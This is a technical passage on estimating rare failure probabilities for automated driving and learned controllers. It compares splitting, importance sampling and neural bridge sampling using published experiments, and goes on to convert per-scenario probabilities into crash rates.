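Suppose the next level is 4 metres. The partial value first falls below 4 at step 2, where it is 3. The algorithm copies steps 0 to 2 and simulates steps 3 and 4 again with fresh randomness. If the smaller margins at the new steps are 2 and −1, the partial values become 8, 6, 3, 2 and −1, and the copy breaks the rule.

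The partial value of an "always" rule is a running minimum, which never rises, so the copy stays below the level. For an "eventually" rule, such as returning to the right-hand lane within four seconds, the partial value is a running maximum, so a run that ends below the level was already below it at step 0. The algorithm would then simulate the whole run again, and the new run might not end below the level.

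Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, combined this scoring method with adaptive multilevel splitting. All four of the rules they tested are "always" rules, and each depends only on the present and the past, so the difficulty with "eventually" does not arise. Their algorithm sets the levels and calculates the estimate in the same way as splitting over scenario settings, but it replaces the discarded runs differently. With N runs and K discards per stage, it works as follows:

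1. Simulate N complete runs. At each step, draw the sensor errors, update the car's estimate of where other vehicles are, choose the steering and acceleration, advance the simulation, and store the partial robustness.
2. Set the next level from the final robustness values, and discard the K safest runs.
3. For each discarded run, pick a survivor at random and find the first step at which its partial robustness fell below the level. Copy the survivor up to that step, including the stored values.
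4. Simulate the rest of each copy with fresh sensor errors, and go back to step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The surviving runs keep the trajectories already simulated for them, so only the K replacements need new simulation. In the air-traffic studies, by contrast, every particle stopped at the level and every copy continued from there.

The stored values come from the monitoring method of Deshmukh and colleagues. For every part of a rule, the program keeps a list of values by time step, which Innes and Ramamoorthy call a work-list. When a new state arrives, the program evaluates the predicates for that state, combines the results, and updates the running minimum without going back over the run.

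Deshmukh and colleagues designed the method to stop a long simulation as soon as its outcome was certain, not to decide where runs branch. For an unfinished run, they calculate the range of robustness values it could still end with. After step 2 of the example, the final value can be at most 3 metres. In most of their experiments, stopping early saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time, and the monitoring added less than 1 per cent.

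That last figure suggests that most of the saving comes from starting each copy partway through a run, rather than from storing the partial values. For a run of 40 steps, recalculating every partial value from scratch means evaluating about 800 states instead of 40, which is probably little work compared with simulating the car. Starting a copy partway through requires a snapshot that includes the memory of the car's tracking software.

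The combination has since become available in general-purpose tools. Quansah and Bonnah include adaptive multilevel splitting in SENTIL, and report that it took 8.3 seconds to estimate a failure probability of one in 10 million in a collision-avoidance problem, compared with 4,200 seconds for plain Monte Carlo. Splitting ran on a graphics processor and plain Monte Carlo on an ordinary one, so the 506-fold speedup is partly due to hardware.

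### A statistical stand-in for the sensor

The randomness in these simulations comes from errors in the car's perception. A neural network trained on real sensor data may behave differently on a simulator's artificial images or laser returns. A *perception error model* makes this artificial sensor data unnecessary. It takes a few exact facts about an obstacle from the simulator, such as its position and how much of it is hidden, and predicts the errors the real detector would make. The simulator adds those errors to the true positions and passes the result to the rest of the driving software.

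Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) first used such a model with importance sampling in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*. Their detector was YOLO-V3, a widely used image network, trained on KITTI, a public collection of traffic photographs. They trained a small neural network on 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict whether the detector would find each one. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model gave the first a higher chance of detection 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model could represent missed vehicles but not detections of vehicles that weren't there.

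In a CARLA test, a car follows another at 70 kilometres per hour, starting 15 metres behind. The front car brakes, and the following car brakes hard if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. The safety rule is that the cars must always stay at least 2 metres apart. They break it only if the detector misses the front car many times in a row. None of 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs broke the rule.

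Their importance sampler learned how often the detector should miss the front car at each distance. It barely changed the miss rate when the cars were far apart and raised it as they got closer. After ten rounds of learning with 100 runs each, 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder sampler, which made the detector miss half of all obstacles regardless of distance, gave estimates of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ with 100 runs and 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with 1,000. Using ten times as many runs raised the estimate about 18,000-fold, so a few heavily weighted runs must have dominated the result.

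A probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is too small to check by plain simulation. Since each run lasts five seconds, this probability corresponds to one crash in roughly 30 million years of continuous braking tests. The figure also depends on the assumption that, given the positions of the cars, a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely.

The same study compared three definitions of robustness. The minimum over time ranks runs by their closest approach, while an average over time favours runs in which the cars stay close for longer. The three definitions gave final estimates of 5.0, 6.8 and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, which are similar given their errors. The choice matters more for trajectory splitting, because an average, unlike the minimum, can rise again after a dangerous moment.

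Innes and Ramamoorthy considered splitting for the braking test. They thought it would handle long sequences of errors better, but that the version that uses Markov chain moves was too slow. Their 2024 method does not use those moves.

### Four rules in one lane change

The 2024 study used PointPillar, a neural network that finds vehicles in lidar data, as its detector. The perception error model consisted of two *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict a value and its uncertainty from similar examples. One predicted whether the detector would miss an obstacle, and the other predicted the error in the obstacle's measured position and angle. Both used the obstacle's two coordinates, rotation, three dimensions and visibility. The data were 65,500 entries from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

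The rest of the driving system ran as normal. A tracking filter combined the noisy detections and estimated whether each vehicle would stay in its lane or move left or right. A controller then solved an optimization problem at every step, balancing eight aims such as holding the target speed, steering smoothly and keeping away from obstacles. The simulation did not run the neural network itself, so the test covers the tracker and the controller together with an approximation of the detector.

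The scenario lasts 4 seconds, divided into 40 steps. The car starts in the centre lane at 20 metres per second and has a target speed of 30. A stationary obstacle blocks its lane 25 metres ahead. A slow vehicle beyond the obstacle pulls into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and another merges from the right after one second. The starting positions and the movements of the other vehicles are the same in every run, and only the perception errors vary.

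The four rules come from an earlier translation of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic:

- Keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead.
- Do not brake unnecessarily.
- Do not hold up traffic by driving too slowly.
- Do not drive faster than the traffic to the left, except when joining from an access road or when the traffic on the left is slow.

A failure here is a broken rule, which need not involve a collision.

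The splitting algorithm started with 250 runs and discarded 25 at each stage. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared it with three other methods. Plain Monte Carlo used 250 runs. A fixed importance sampler generated runs in which half of all obstacles were missed and the positions of the rest had random errors. An adaptive importance sampler trained a neural network over ten stages of 250 runs each, using the 10 per cent of runs with the lowest robustness. The reference values came from 100,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. The table gives the estimated violations per 100,000 runs and, for splitting, the reported spread over repetitions.

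| Rule | Plain Monte Carlo | Fixed importance sampling | Adaptive importance sampling | Splitting | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 1,200 | 0.0014 | 0.71 | 880 ± 620 | 910 |
| Unnecessary braking | 0 | 0.0028 | under 10⁻¹² | 150 ± 210 | 200 |
| Traffic flow | 0 | 0.0020 | under 10⁻¹² | 470 ± 340 | 360 |
| Faster than left traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 ± 180 | 4.8 |

Both importance samplers failed badly. For the traffic-flow rule, the adaptive sampler produced more violations as it learned, but its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that it had converged on a small set of unlikely violations. For the left-traffic rule, the adaptive sampler stopped making progress after about six stages and never found a violation. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about 23 violations of the safe-distance rule in the 2,500 runs that the adaptive sampler used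 for learning.

Splitting gave estimates within about a third of the reference values for the first three rules. The estimate for safe distance was within 3 per cent, but this is partly luck. If the printed spreads are standard deviations over five repetitions, the average for that rule has a standard error of about 30 per cent.

The comparison with plain Monte Carlo is less favourable to splitting than the table suggests. Each stage keeps 90 per cent of the runs, so the first rule, with a probability of 910 in 100,000, needs about 45 stages and 1,100 partial simulations on top of the first 250 runs. The second and third rules need between 1,300 and 1,500 partial simulations. If each partial simulation covers half a run on average, splitting takes as much simulation as 800 to 1,000 complete runs. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo would have relative errors of about 37, 71 and 55 per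 cent for the three rules, whereas the spreads for splitting are 68, 105 and 94 per cent of the reference values.

Five repetitions give only a rough estimate of the spread, so splitting may not really be worse, but these results don't show that it is better. They fit the OpenPilot study, where splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo when the failure probability was above about 0.001, as it is for all three rules here. The ideal theory predicts relative errors of 14 to 17 per cent for splitting with these settings, so the resemblance between copies probably increases the error a great deal. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that reusing parts of earlier runs makes a fair comparison of methods hard, and plan to repeat theirs with equal computation.

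### The rarest rule

Splitting should be most useful for the left-traffic rule, but its estimate of 35 in 100,000 is about seven times the reference of 4.8 in 100,000. The reference is weak because it rests on about five violations. (Exactly 100,000 runs can't produce a count of 4.8, so the number of runs or the printed figure must be slightly off.) The 95 per cent interval for a count of five is about 1.6 to 12, so chance in the reference alone doesn't explain the gap.

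The spread of 180 in 100,000 would easily cover the gap, but it can't be right as printed. Five estimates that are all zero or above and average 35 can have a standard deviation of at most 78, which occurs when four are zero and the fifth is 175. The table of results may contain a misprint, or the figure may not be a standard deviation. One guess is that four repetitions ended in extinction and counted as zero, leaving a single estimate of 175, which is close to the printed 180.

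Some entries for the importance samplers have the same problem. Their spreads are about three times their means. Five repetitions can't produce a spread that large, but ten can if one of them supplies nearly the whole total. Even ten repetitions couldn't produce the spread for the left-traffic rule. The experiment therefore shows that splitting can find violations of this rule where the other methods found none, but it doesn't show that splitting can estimate how often they happen.

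The number of runs discarded per stage, which Innes and Ramamoorthy varied from 2 to 225 out of 250, also affected the results. For the left-traffic rule, both very low and very high values caused an unacceptable number of extinctions. In this algorithm, an extinction occurs when all the runs end up with the same robustness and none lies below the next level.

The running minimum makes such ties likely, because simulating the rest of a run again doesn't change its score if the most dangerous moment has already passed. In the five-step example, the copy branches at step 2 with a value of 3 metres. If the new steps 3 and 4 both have margins above 3 metres, the copy's final robustness is exactly 3 metres, and so is that of every other copy that branches there and stays above 3 metres. Discarding many runs at once makes ties even more likely, because all the replacements then descend from a few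 survivors.

Because of these ties, the theory by Bréhier and colleagues is little help in choosing the number here. A tester with a new rule would have to find a workable number by trial and error, with no reference value to check the estimate against.

### Scores derived from a formal model

Robustness measures how close a run has come to breaking a rule, not how likely the run is to break it later. A car that has just lost track of the vehicle ahead gets the same value as one that is tracking it well, if the gaps and speeds are the same. For some systems, a computer can work out a better score from a complete description of how the system works.

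Researchers call the score an *importance function*, and it is higher for states closer to failure. The usual method searches backwards from the failure states and counts the fewest events that separate each state from failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to systems whose failures depend on timing.

The simplest example is a site with mains electricity and a backup battery. The system fails if the mains fails while the battery is being repaired. The battery fails after 9.8 to 12 units of time and takes at most 0.1 to repair. The mains fails after 18 to 20. On the shortest path to system failure, the battery fails early, is repaired and fails early again, and the mains then fails before the second repair is complete. This can't happen before time 19.6. If the simulator has drawn 9.9 for the battery and 19.9 for the mains,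 the system is four events from failure. If it has drawn 9.9 and 18.4, the mains will fail too soon for this path, and the system is 14 events from failure. A score that records only which parts are working gives both cases the same value.

The researchers also tested the method on a larger model with four components and a failure probability of about 5.2 in 10 million. In 30 minutes of computation, the estimates per 10 million were 1.8 ± 3.6 with plain Monte Carlo, 7.1 ± 7.0 with splitting using the older score, and 4.3 ± 1.4 with splitting using the best of the new scores. This model is still small, and the researchers designed it to show the benefit of timing information. They warn that the backward search can produce an unmanageable number of cases in larger models.

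Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, add two improvements. The simulator redraws the remaining time on each timer, given how long it has already run, as Ma and Blom did for the driver's reaction delay in fog. It also abandons runs that can no longer reach failure before the time limit. They tested these changes on two models of failing equipment and one of a queue, with failure probabilities as low as 1.7 in 100 million. Redrawing the timers helped most where failure needed a particular combination of timings, and abandoning runs helped most in the queue.

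All of this requires a list of the system's states, the events that connect them, and the shortest and longest time each event can take. Engineers can write such a list for a battery and a repair crew, but not for a neural network that interprets lidar data. The modes in the air-traffic study have the same limitation. Checking a written traffic rule requires only the positions and speeds of the vehicles, which the simulator already has.

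## Learned controllers and the shapes of their failure regions

Splitting relies on small changes to the inputs making only small changes to the score. For some learned controllers, they make large ones.

### Good on average

Many learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to maximize its average reward. Rare failures hardly affect that average. If a normal run earns 900 points and a failure earns 100, one failure in 50,000 runs lowers the average by 0.016 points.

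Sinha and colleagues compared two published controllers for CarRacing, a simple driving game with a randomly generated track. AttentionAgent earned 903 points on average and WorldModel 899, with standard deviations of 49 and 46. The game counts as solved at an average of 900 over 100 runs, so only AttentionAgent passes. But AttentionAgent earned 150 points or fewer in about 25 runs per million, compared with about 9.5 for WorldModel. If AttentionAgent's rewards followed a normal distribution, 150 points would be 15 standard deviations below its average, and scores that low would occur about once in 10⁵³ runs.

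Flight controllers show a similar gap between ordinary and extreme behaviour. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several learned controllers on a small aircraft with faulty control surfaces. When the fault stayed constant, all of them kept the aircraft stable, and their errors had similar standard deviations. When the rudder fluttered, which was not in their training, the worst error was about 160 metres for a standard network and under 30 metres for networks whose weights adapt to the fault. These figures come from one set of simulations and don't measure how often such errors would occur.

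Estimates of p should also use the deployment version of the controller, since the version used in training can have a different failure probability. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to copy recorded movements, reports that a few recordings still fail in a few places after the average reward has reached its target. Failure counts from training were a poor guide to those places, because the policy in training acts with added noise and in randomized conditions, and some movements fail only under deployment conditions. The training program therefore tests the deployment version separately every 125 rounds and starts 15 per cent of new training runs around the places where that version failed.

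Plain Monte Carlo is the standard way to evaluate learned controllers, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) warned in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it can miss failures entirely and lead to the deployment of unsafe controllers. Splitting should help, but only if its Markov chains don't get stuck.

### Where Markov chains get stuck

The *failure region* is the set of input lists that make the controller fail. Each level of splitting has its own larger region, which the Markov chain has to explore.

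Suppose a region is a curved band 1 unit long and 0.01 units wide. Most random steps much longer than 0.01 land outside the band and are rejected. Steps of 0.01 are often accepted, but a random walk needs about (1/0.01)², or 10,000, to get from one end to the other. A splitting algorithm that allows ten moves per copy therefore leaves nearly every copy close to its parent.

Jumps and plateaus in the score cause a different problem. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, expect both when testing autonomous systems. Intermediate levels can't be placed across a jump, and on a plateau the score doesn't distinguish runs that are likely to lead to failure from runs that aren't. Delecki and colleagues point out that a chain that targets failures directly, without intermediate levels, rejects every safe proposal, and nearly all proposals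 are safe when failures are rare.

The failures may also lie in several separate regions. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* explains that Markov chains can get trapped in one region and give an inaccurate estimate. It chooses the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes another variant, which draws the samples at each level from an importance-sampling distribution instead of a Markov chain. This avoids the correlation between each sample and the one it was generated from, but brings back the problem of finding a good proposal distribution.

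### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues designed *neural bridge sampling* to move through awkward regions more easily. It resembles splitting, but instead of setting hard levels it multiplies the base density b(x) by a penalty factor that shrinks smoothly as a run gets safer:

ρₖ(x) = b(x) × exp( −βₖ × max(f(x) − γ, 0) ).

Here f(x) is the score, γ is the failure threshold, and βₖ sets the strength of the penalty in round k. A failing run has no penalty. With β = 0 no run has a penalty, so ρ₀ is the base density. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on failures.

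Suppose the lane change has a failure threshold of 0.1 seconds and β is 1 per second. A run with a smallest time-to-collision of 1.1 seconds gets a factor of 0.37, and a run with 3.1 seconds gets 0.05. Splitting with a level at 1.5 seconds would give the first run a factor of 1 and the second a factor of 0. Because the exponential factor never reaches zero, a chain can pass through somewhat safer runs as it moves from one dangerous region to another.

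The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N runs from the base distribution and simulate them.
2. Increase β until the extra penalty, averaged over the current runs, is a chosen fraction. Sinha and colleagues used 0.3. (The last increase can be smaller.)
3. Copy runs at random in proportion to their extra penalty factors, so that dangerous runs get more copies.
4. Move every copy by several steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, described below.
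5. Train a normalizing flow, also described below, on the new runs.
6. Estimate the ratio between the new and old distributions, and multiply the running estimate by it.
7. Go back to step 2 until a large enough share of the runs fail, then multiply by that share.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* treats the list of settings as the position of a ball on a landscape that is lower where ρₖ is higher. Each move gives the ball a random push and follows its path for a short time. The slope comes partly from the *gradient* of the score, a list of how fast the score changes with each input, so the ball can follow a curved valley instead of landing outside it. An accept-or-reject test at the end of each move corrects for numerical errors in the path.

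Pushing every run straight towards lower scores would be simpler, but it would ruin the estimate because the runs would no longer appear in their natural proportions. In one test problem, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and score −min(|x₁|, x₂), following the gradient squeezes the runs onto the lines where x₂ = |x₁|. The rolling ball avoids this because its motion preserves volume in the combined space of positions and velocities.

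The ratio in step 6 compares the *normalizing constants* of two neighbouring distributions. The normalizing constant Zₖ is the total of ρₖ(x) over all possible inputs, so Z₀ is 1, and with a very strong penalty Z equals the failure probability. Splitting estimates each ratio from the old runs alone, as the share that pass the next level. *Bridge sampling* uses both the old runs and the new ones:

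Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ ( mean of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over the old runs ) / ( mean of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over the new runs ).

This is accurate if the two distributions overlap well. More rounds would increase the overlap but need more simulations. Sinha and colleagues instead use a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that computes a reversible transformation. They train it to turn the current runs into a roughly standard normal distribution, so that a thin curved band becomes a round cloud. The ball can roll much further in the cloud, and neighbouring distributions overlap almost completely once the flow has transformed both.

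With N runs per round, K rounds and T moves per round, the method takes N(1 + KT) simulations, plus 2KN for the ratio calculations with the flow. With 1,000 runs per round, ten rounds and eight moves per round, the total is 101,000 simulations, including 20,000 for the ratio calculations.

In theory, the computation required grows with the square of the logarithm of p, as for ideal splitting. But the proof relies on many runs and on chains that mix fully, and the difficulty here is that chains often don't mix. When the flow is used, the proof also relies on training finding the best possible transformation, which Sinha and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee for deep networks.

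The penalty also has a sharp bend at the failure threshold. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Sinha and colleagues argued that this bend violates the conditions for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and asked them not to use the algorithm on safety-critical systems. Sinha and colleagues reply in an appendix that the accept-or-reject test still leads to the right distribution in the long run. That seems right, so the bend should cause some moves to be rejected but not bias the result. The reviewer also wanted a test with a known answer. The two-input problem provides one. Its exact failure probability is 3.6 in a million, and the method's typical error there was 7 per cent.

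### The same budget for every method

Sinha and colleagues ran plain Monte Carlo, adaptive multilevel splitting and neural bridge sampling ten times on each of six tests, with between 71,000 and 111,000 simulations per trial. Splitting used a population of 780 to 920 runs, discarded 10 per cent of them per round and gave each replacement ten moves.

The table gives the relative mean-square error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)² over the ten trials. Its square root is a typical relative error, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 10 per cent, and a value of 1 corresponds to 100 per cent. "No flow" is neural bridge sampling with the penalty and gradients but without the normalizing flow. For the two CarRacing controllers, the reference values are too uncertain to measure bias, so their figures include only the variance.

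| Test | Random inputs | Failures per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | No flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input problem | 2 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket, stronger boosters | 100 | 23 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket, weaker boosters | 100 | 240 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
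| CarRacing, AttentionAgent | 24 | about 25 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| CarRacing, WorldModel | 24 | about 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of these errors. For plain Monte Carlo, the formula 1/(Np) gives the expected error for a given number of simulations. The next table compares splitting's error with that value and with splitting's own ideal case.

| Test | Plain Monte Carlo, expected | Splitting, ideal | Splitting, measured | Measured relative to ideal |
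|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input problem | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 1.1 times |
| MountainCar | 0.62 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 42 times |
| Rocket, stronger boosters | 0.48 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 2.4 times |
| Rocket, weaker boosters | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.3 times |
| CarRacing, AttentionAgent | 0.44 | 0.014 | 1.02 | 75 times |
| CarRacing, WorldModel | 1.04 | 0.013 | 0.82 | 61 times |

Splitting came close to its ideal on the two-input problem and the rockets. On the three neural controllers, its error was 40 to 75 times the ideal, which eliminated its advantage over plain Monte Carlo. By the measured figures, splitting looks clearly worse than plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar and slightly better on AttentionAgent. By the expected figures, the two methods are about equal on MountainCar, and splitting is worse on AttentionAgent. By either set of figures, a tester would have gained little or nothing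 from using splitting.

### A formally verified controller

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 points per step at full power. Ivanov and colleagues built a neural network with 337 parameters for this task. They proved that, with this network in control, the car earns more than 90 points from every starting position in a certain range when it starts at rest.

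Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the game's units. In 50 million plain Monte Carlo runs, the controller earned 90 points or fewer in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a car that starts with a random velocity is practically never exactly at rest, so the proof covers almost none of these runs.

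These failures are mild, because 100 steps at full power bring the total down to 90 even if the car reaches the goal. But Sinha and colleagues describe the failure region as extremely irregular, with sharp curvature. One likely reason is that a car that just misses the top has to roll back and try again. That adds many steps, so a tiny change in starting velocity can change the score abruptly.

Gradients alone reduced the error only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.39. With the flow, it fell to 0.095, which corresponds to a typical relative error of 31 per cent. The controller has only two random inputs, so a tester could also have plotted the score on a fine grid and seen the failure region directly.

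### Rockets in gusty wind

In the rocket test, 100 random inputs determine the wind, five for each second of a 20-second descent. The rocket follows a path calculated in advance, and its booster thrusters correct errors in position and velocity by a fixed formula. This controller is conventional, so the test provides a contrast to those with neural controllers. The rocket fails if it lands more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad.

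Splitting had a typical relative error of 18 per cent for the rocket with stronger boosters, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 15 times as many simulations to match it. Splitting probably did well because its score, the landing distance from the centre, changes gradually as gusts add up. A run that lands 12 metres from the centre is therefore a good starting point for generating one that lands 15 metres away.

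The estimates are also useful for design. A rocket whose boosters can supply 10 per cent of the main engine's thrust fails about ten times as often as one whose boosters can supply 15 per cent. Neural bridge sampling could show with confidence that even the rocket with stronger boosters failed more often than the target of one in 100,000 landings, which plain Monte Carlo could not do with the same budget.

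Delecki and colleagues write that earlier Markov chain methods, including this one and the splitting used by Norden and colleagues, are generally feasible only with few inputs. The rocket results don't fit this. Splitting succeeded with 100 inputs and failed with two, so the shape of the failure region mattered more in these tests than the number of inputs. The rocket's wind model helps because its gusts are all nearly independent. A hundred inputs that interact in complicated ways could be much harder to handle.

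### Two racing controllers

CarRacing builds each track from 12 checkpoints, each with a random angle and distance from the centre, which gives 24 inputs. AttentionAgent picks out the most relevant patches of the game's image and uses them to steer. WorldModel compresses the whole image into a short list of numbers and uses a recurrent network to predict what comes next. A run takes up to a minute to simulate.

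Neural bridge sampling showed that WorldModel fails less often than AttentionAgent, while plain Monte Carlo with the same budget couldn't distinguish the two controllers below a reward of about 160. The reference values come from 2 million runs per controller, with about 50 failures for AttentionAgent and 19 for WorldModel. Given the random error in such small counts, AttentionAgent probably fails between 1.5 and 4.5 times as often as WorldModel.

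AttentionAgent's failures fall into two groups and WorldModel's into one. Both controllers fail mainly where neighbouring checkpoints differ greatly in angle or distance.

The choice of score may partly explain the poor result for splitting. The reward depends mostly on how much of the track the car covers, so a total of 150 means the car covered only about a quarter. A car that nearly slides off at every corner but finishes the lap gets almost the same reward as one that stays in the middle. Like time-to-collision with a car in the blind spot, the reward gives no warning of failure. The smallest distance to the edge of the track might have been a better score for splitting, but the study didn't try it.

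For the same reason, these experiments can't show that learning itself produces irregular failure regions. The rocket differs from the games in its score, its physics and its randomness as well as its controller. A fair comparison would test a neural controller and a conventional one in the same simulator with the same score.

A tester can still check whether splitting is working on a particular controller by repeating the computation and comparing the spread of the estimates with the ideal formula. This check would have exposed all three bad cases, though it wouldn't expose a failure region that every repetition misses. Even on the two-input problem, where splitting worked almost perfectly, it beat plain Monte Carlo only for probabilities below about 0.001, the same limit as in the OpenPilot test.

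### What gradients and surrogates cost

The comparison assumes that one call to the simulator returns both the score and its gradient. Some simulators can calculate gradients, but only by tracing the effect of every input through the physics and the controller, so the test is no longer black-box. The calculation also takes time that the table doesn't include.

A black-box tester can instead estimate each gradient by changing one input at a time and measuring the effect. For the rocket, this takes 100 extra simulations per gradient, which raises the total from 91,000 to about 9 million if every simulation needs a gradient. Plain Monte Carlo with 9 million runs would have a relative mean-square error of about 0.005, half that of neural bridge sampling.

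CarRacing provides no gradients because it has to render images. Sinha and colleagues therefore fitted a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the score from the inputs, and took gradients from that. They used a Gaussian process and regularly refitted it to the latest 1,000 simulations, which took negligible time compared with running the simulations. The accept-or-reject test still used the real game, so a poor surrogate should mainly cause wasted moves. With the surrogate, the method needed about half as many simulations as the expected number for plain Monte Carlo on AttentionAgent, and about a ninth as many on WorldModel.

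Surrogates can also replace some of the simulations. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) fits a local approximation of the score inside subset simulation. *SCARCE* (2026) applies subset simulation to vision and language models rather than controllers. It keeps the usual levels and Markov chains but uses a learned score. The last level must still be the true failure event, or the product of the conditional probabilities estimates the probability of a different event.

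A surrogate can be badly wrong about failures if its training data contain none. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which neural networks replaced the physics calculations for a walking robot. The 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls. Policies trained in these networks fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes simulated by the networks, but in all 80 episodes that used real physics calculations. Splitting inside such a network would produce an estimate that is precise but useless as a measure of the real failure rate. The Gaussian process for CarRacing was safer because its training runs moved closer to failure each round.

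Scattered failures are also hard for surrogates. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses a Gaussian process to locate failures, encloses them in one convex shape and draws more runs from inside it. It reports faster convergence on a cruise-control problem. When failures are scattered, one convex shape would also contain many safe runs, and the paper suggests using several shapes instead. To limit the weights, a fixed share of the runs still comes from the base distribution. If that share is 10 per cent, no run can have a weight above 10. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) also combines a surrogate with importance sampling, and warns that its use of a discrete set of points may not scale to many inputs.

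Normalizing flows can need a lot of data too. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) trains a flow and then searches for failures in the transformed space. For its robotics problems, training took between 100,000 and 1 million simulated trials, at least as many as neural bridge sampling used for its entire AttentionAgent computation. That many trials is practical with a simple robot model but not with a simulator that takes a minute per run.

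Running time depends on how many simulations can run at once. For WorldModel, splitting needs about 1,100 simulations one after another, and neural bridge sampling needs about 100. If each simulation takes a minute and 1,000 copies of the game can run in parallel, splitting takes about 18 hours and neural bridge sampling takes less than two. On a single machine with 96 processors, both take about 18 hours.

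### Starting from a known failure

Lipkis and Agogino of NASA use reinforcement learning to test the system. They first run adaptive stress testing to find the most probable failure, then start their Markov chains from it. This avoids the long period that a chain started elsewhere needs to reach the failures.

To estimate the probability, they use a smooth penalty much like that of Sinha and colleagues:

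b(x) × exp( β d(x) / ln θ ),

where d(x) is the smallest distance to failure during the run, β is a fixed scale and θ is a number between 0 and 1. Near θ = 0 the penalty vanishes, and near θ = 1 only failures remain. The algorithm draws many values of θ at random, runs a chain for each and averages a quantity that depends on d(x). The result is an estimate of the logarithm of p. This suits tiny probabilities, because the estimate of p can never be negative or dominated by a few enormous weights. It needs no gradients, only a measure of distance.

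They tested the method on two simple example problems and found it accurate and stable, with a small upward bias that shrank as the number of samples grew. But every chain starts from the same failure. In the motorway example, that would be the lorry crash, which accounts for only 4 per cent of all failures. Chains with a weak penalty can move from there to the blind-spot crashes, but those with a strong penalty may never leave, and the estimate can then be too high or too low.

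## From a probability per scenario to a rate of crashes and injuries

A splitting method estimates a probability of failure per run, but regulators and manufacturers set targets per hour or per mile, and often for injuries rather than failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed a system for automated driving in motorway traffic jams, sets a separate target for each level of injury. In its illustrative example, manual driving in such traffic produces 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. The automated car must therefore cause fewer than 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per 10 million hours, with a safety margin on top. To compare a probability per cut-in with this target, the tester must know how many cut-ins the car meets in an hour.

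### Exposure times failure probability

The number of times a car meets a type of scenario, per hour or per kilometre, is its *exposure* to that scenario. If eᵢ is the exposure to scenario type i and pᵢ is the failure probability for that type, the failure rate is

rate = Σ eᵢ pᵢ.

The table gives an invented example with two types: cut-ins, and the stationary tail of a traffic jam.

| Scenario type | Encounters per 100 km | Failure probability per encounter | Failures per 100 million km |
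|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.5 | 2 in a million | 1 |
| Tail of a traffic jam | 0.02 | 5 in 100,000 | 1 |

Cut-ins and jam tails together give two failures per 100 million km. A jam tail is 25 times as likely as a cut-in to end in failure, but the car meets it a twenty-fifth as often. Halving either failure probability would therefore lower the rate by the same amount, although an engineer who looked only at those probabilities would work on the jam tails.

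An error in a scenario's exposure causes the same relative error in its contribution to the rate. If the car meets one cut-in per 100 km instead of 0.5, cut-ins cause two failures per 100 million km and the total rises to three. More simulation doesn't reduce this error. If splitting has a relative error of 10 per cent and the exposure has an independent error of 50 per cent, their product has an error of about 51 per cent, and eliminating the splitting error would only reduce this to 50 per cent.

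Exposure also depends on how the car drives. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) therefore object in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that exposures measured with human drivers may not apply to automated cars. An automated car that leaves long gaps gives other drivers more room to cut in. If the longer gaps halve the probability of failure per cut-in but double the number of cut-ins, the failure rate stays the same, although a test that measures only the probability shows a twofold improvement.

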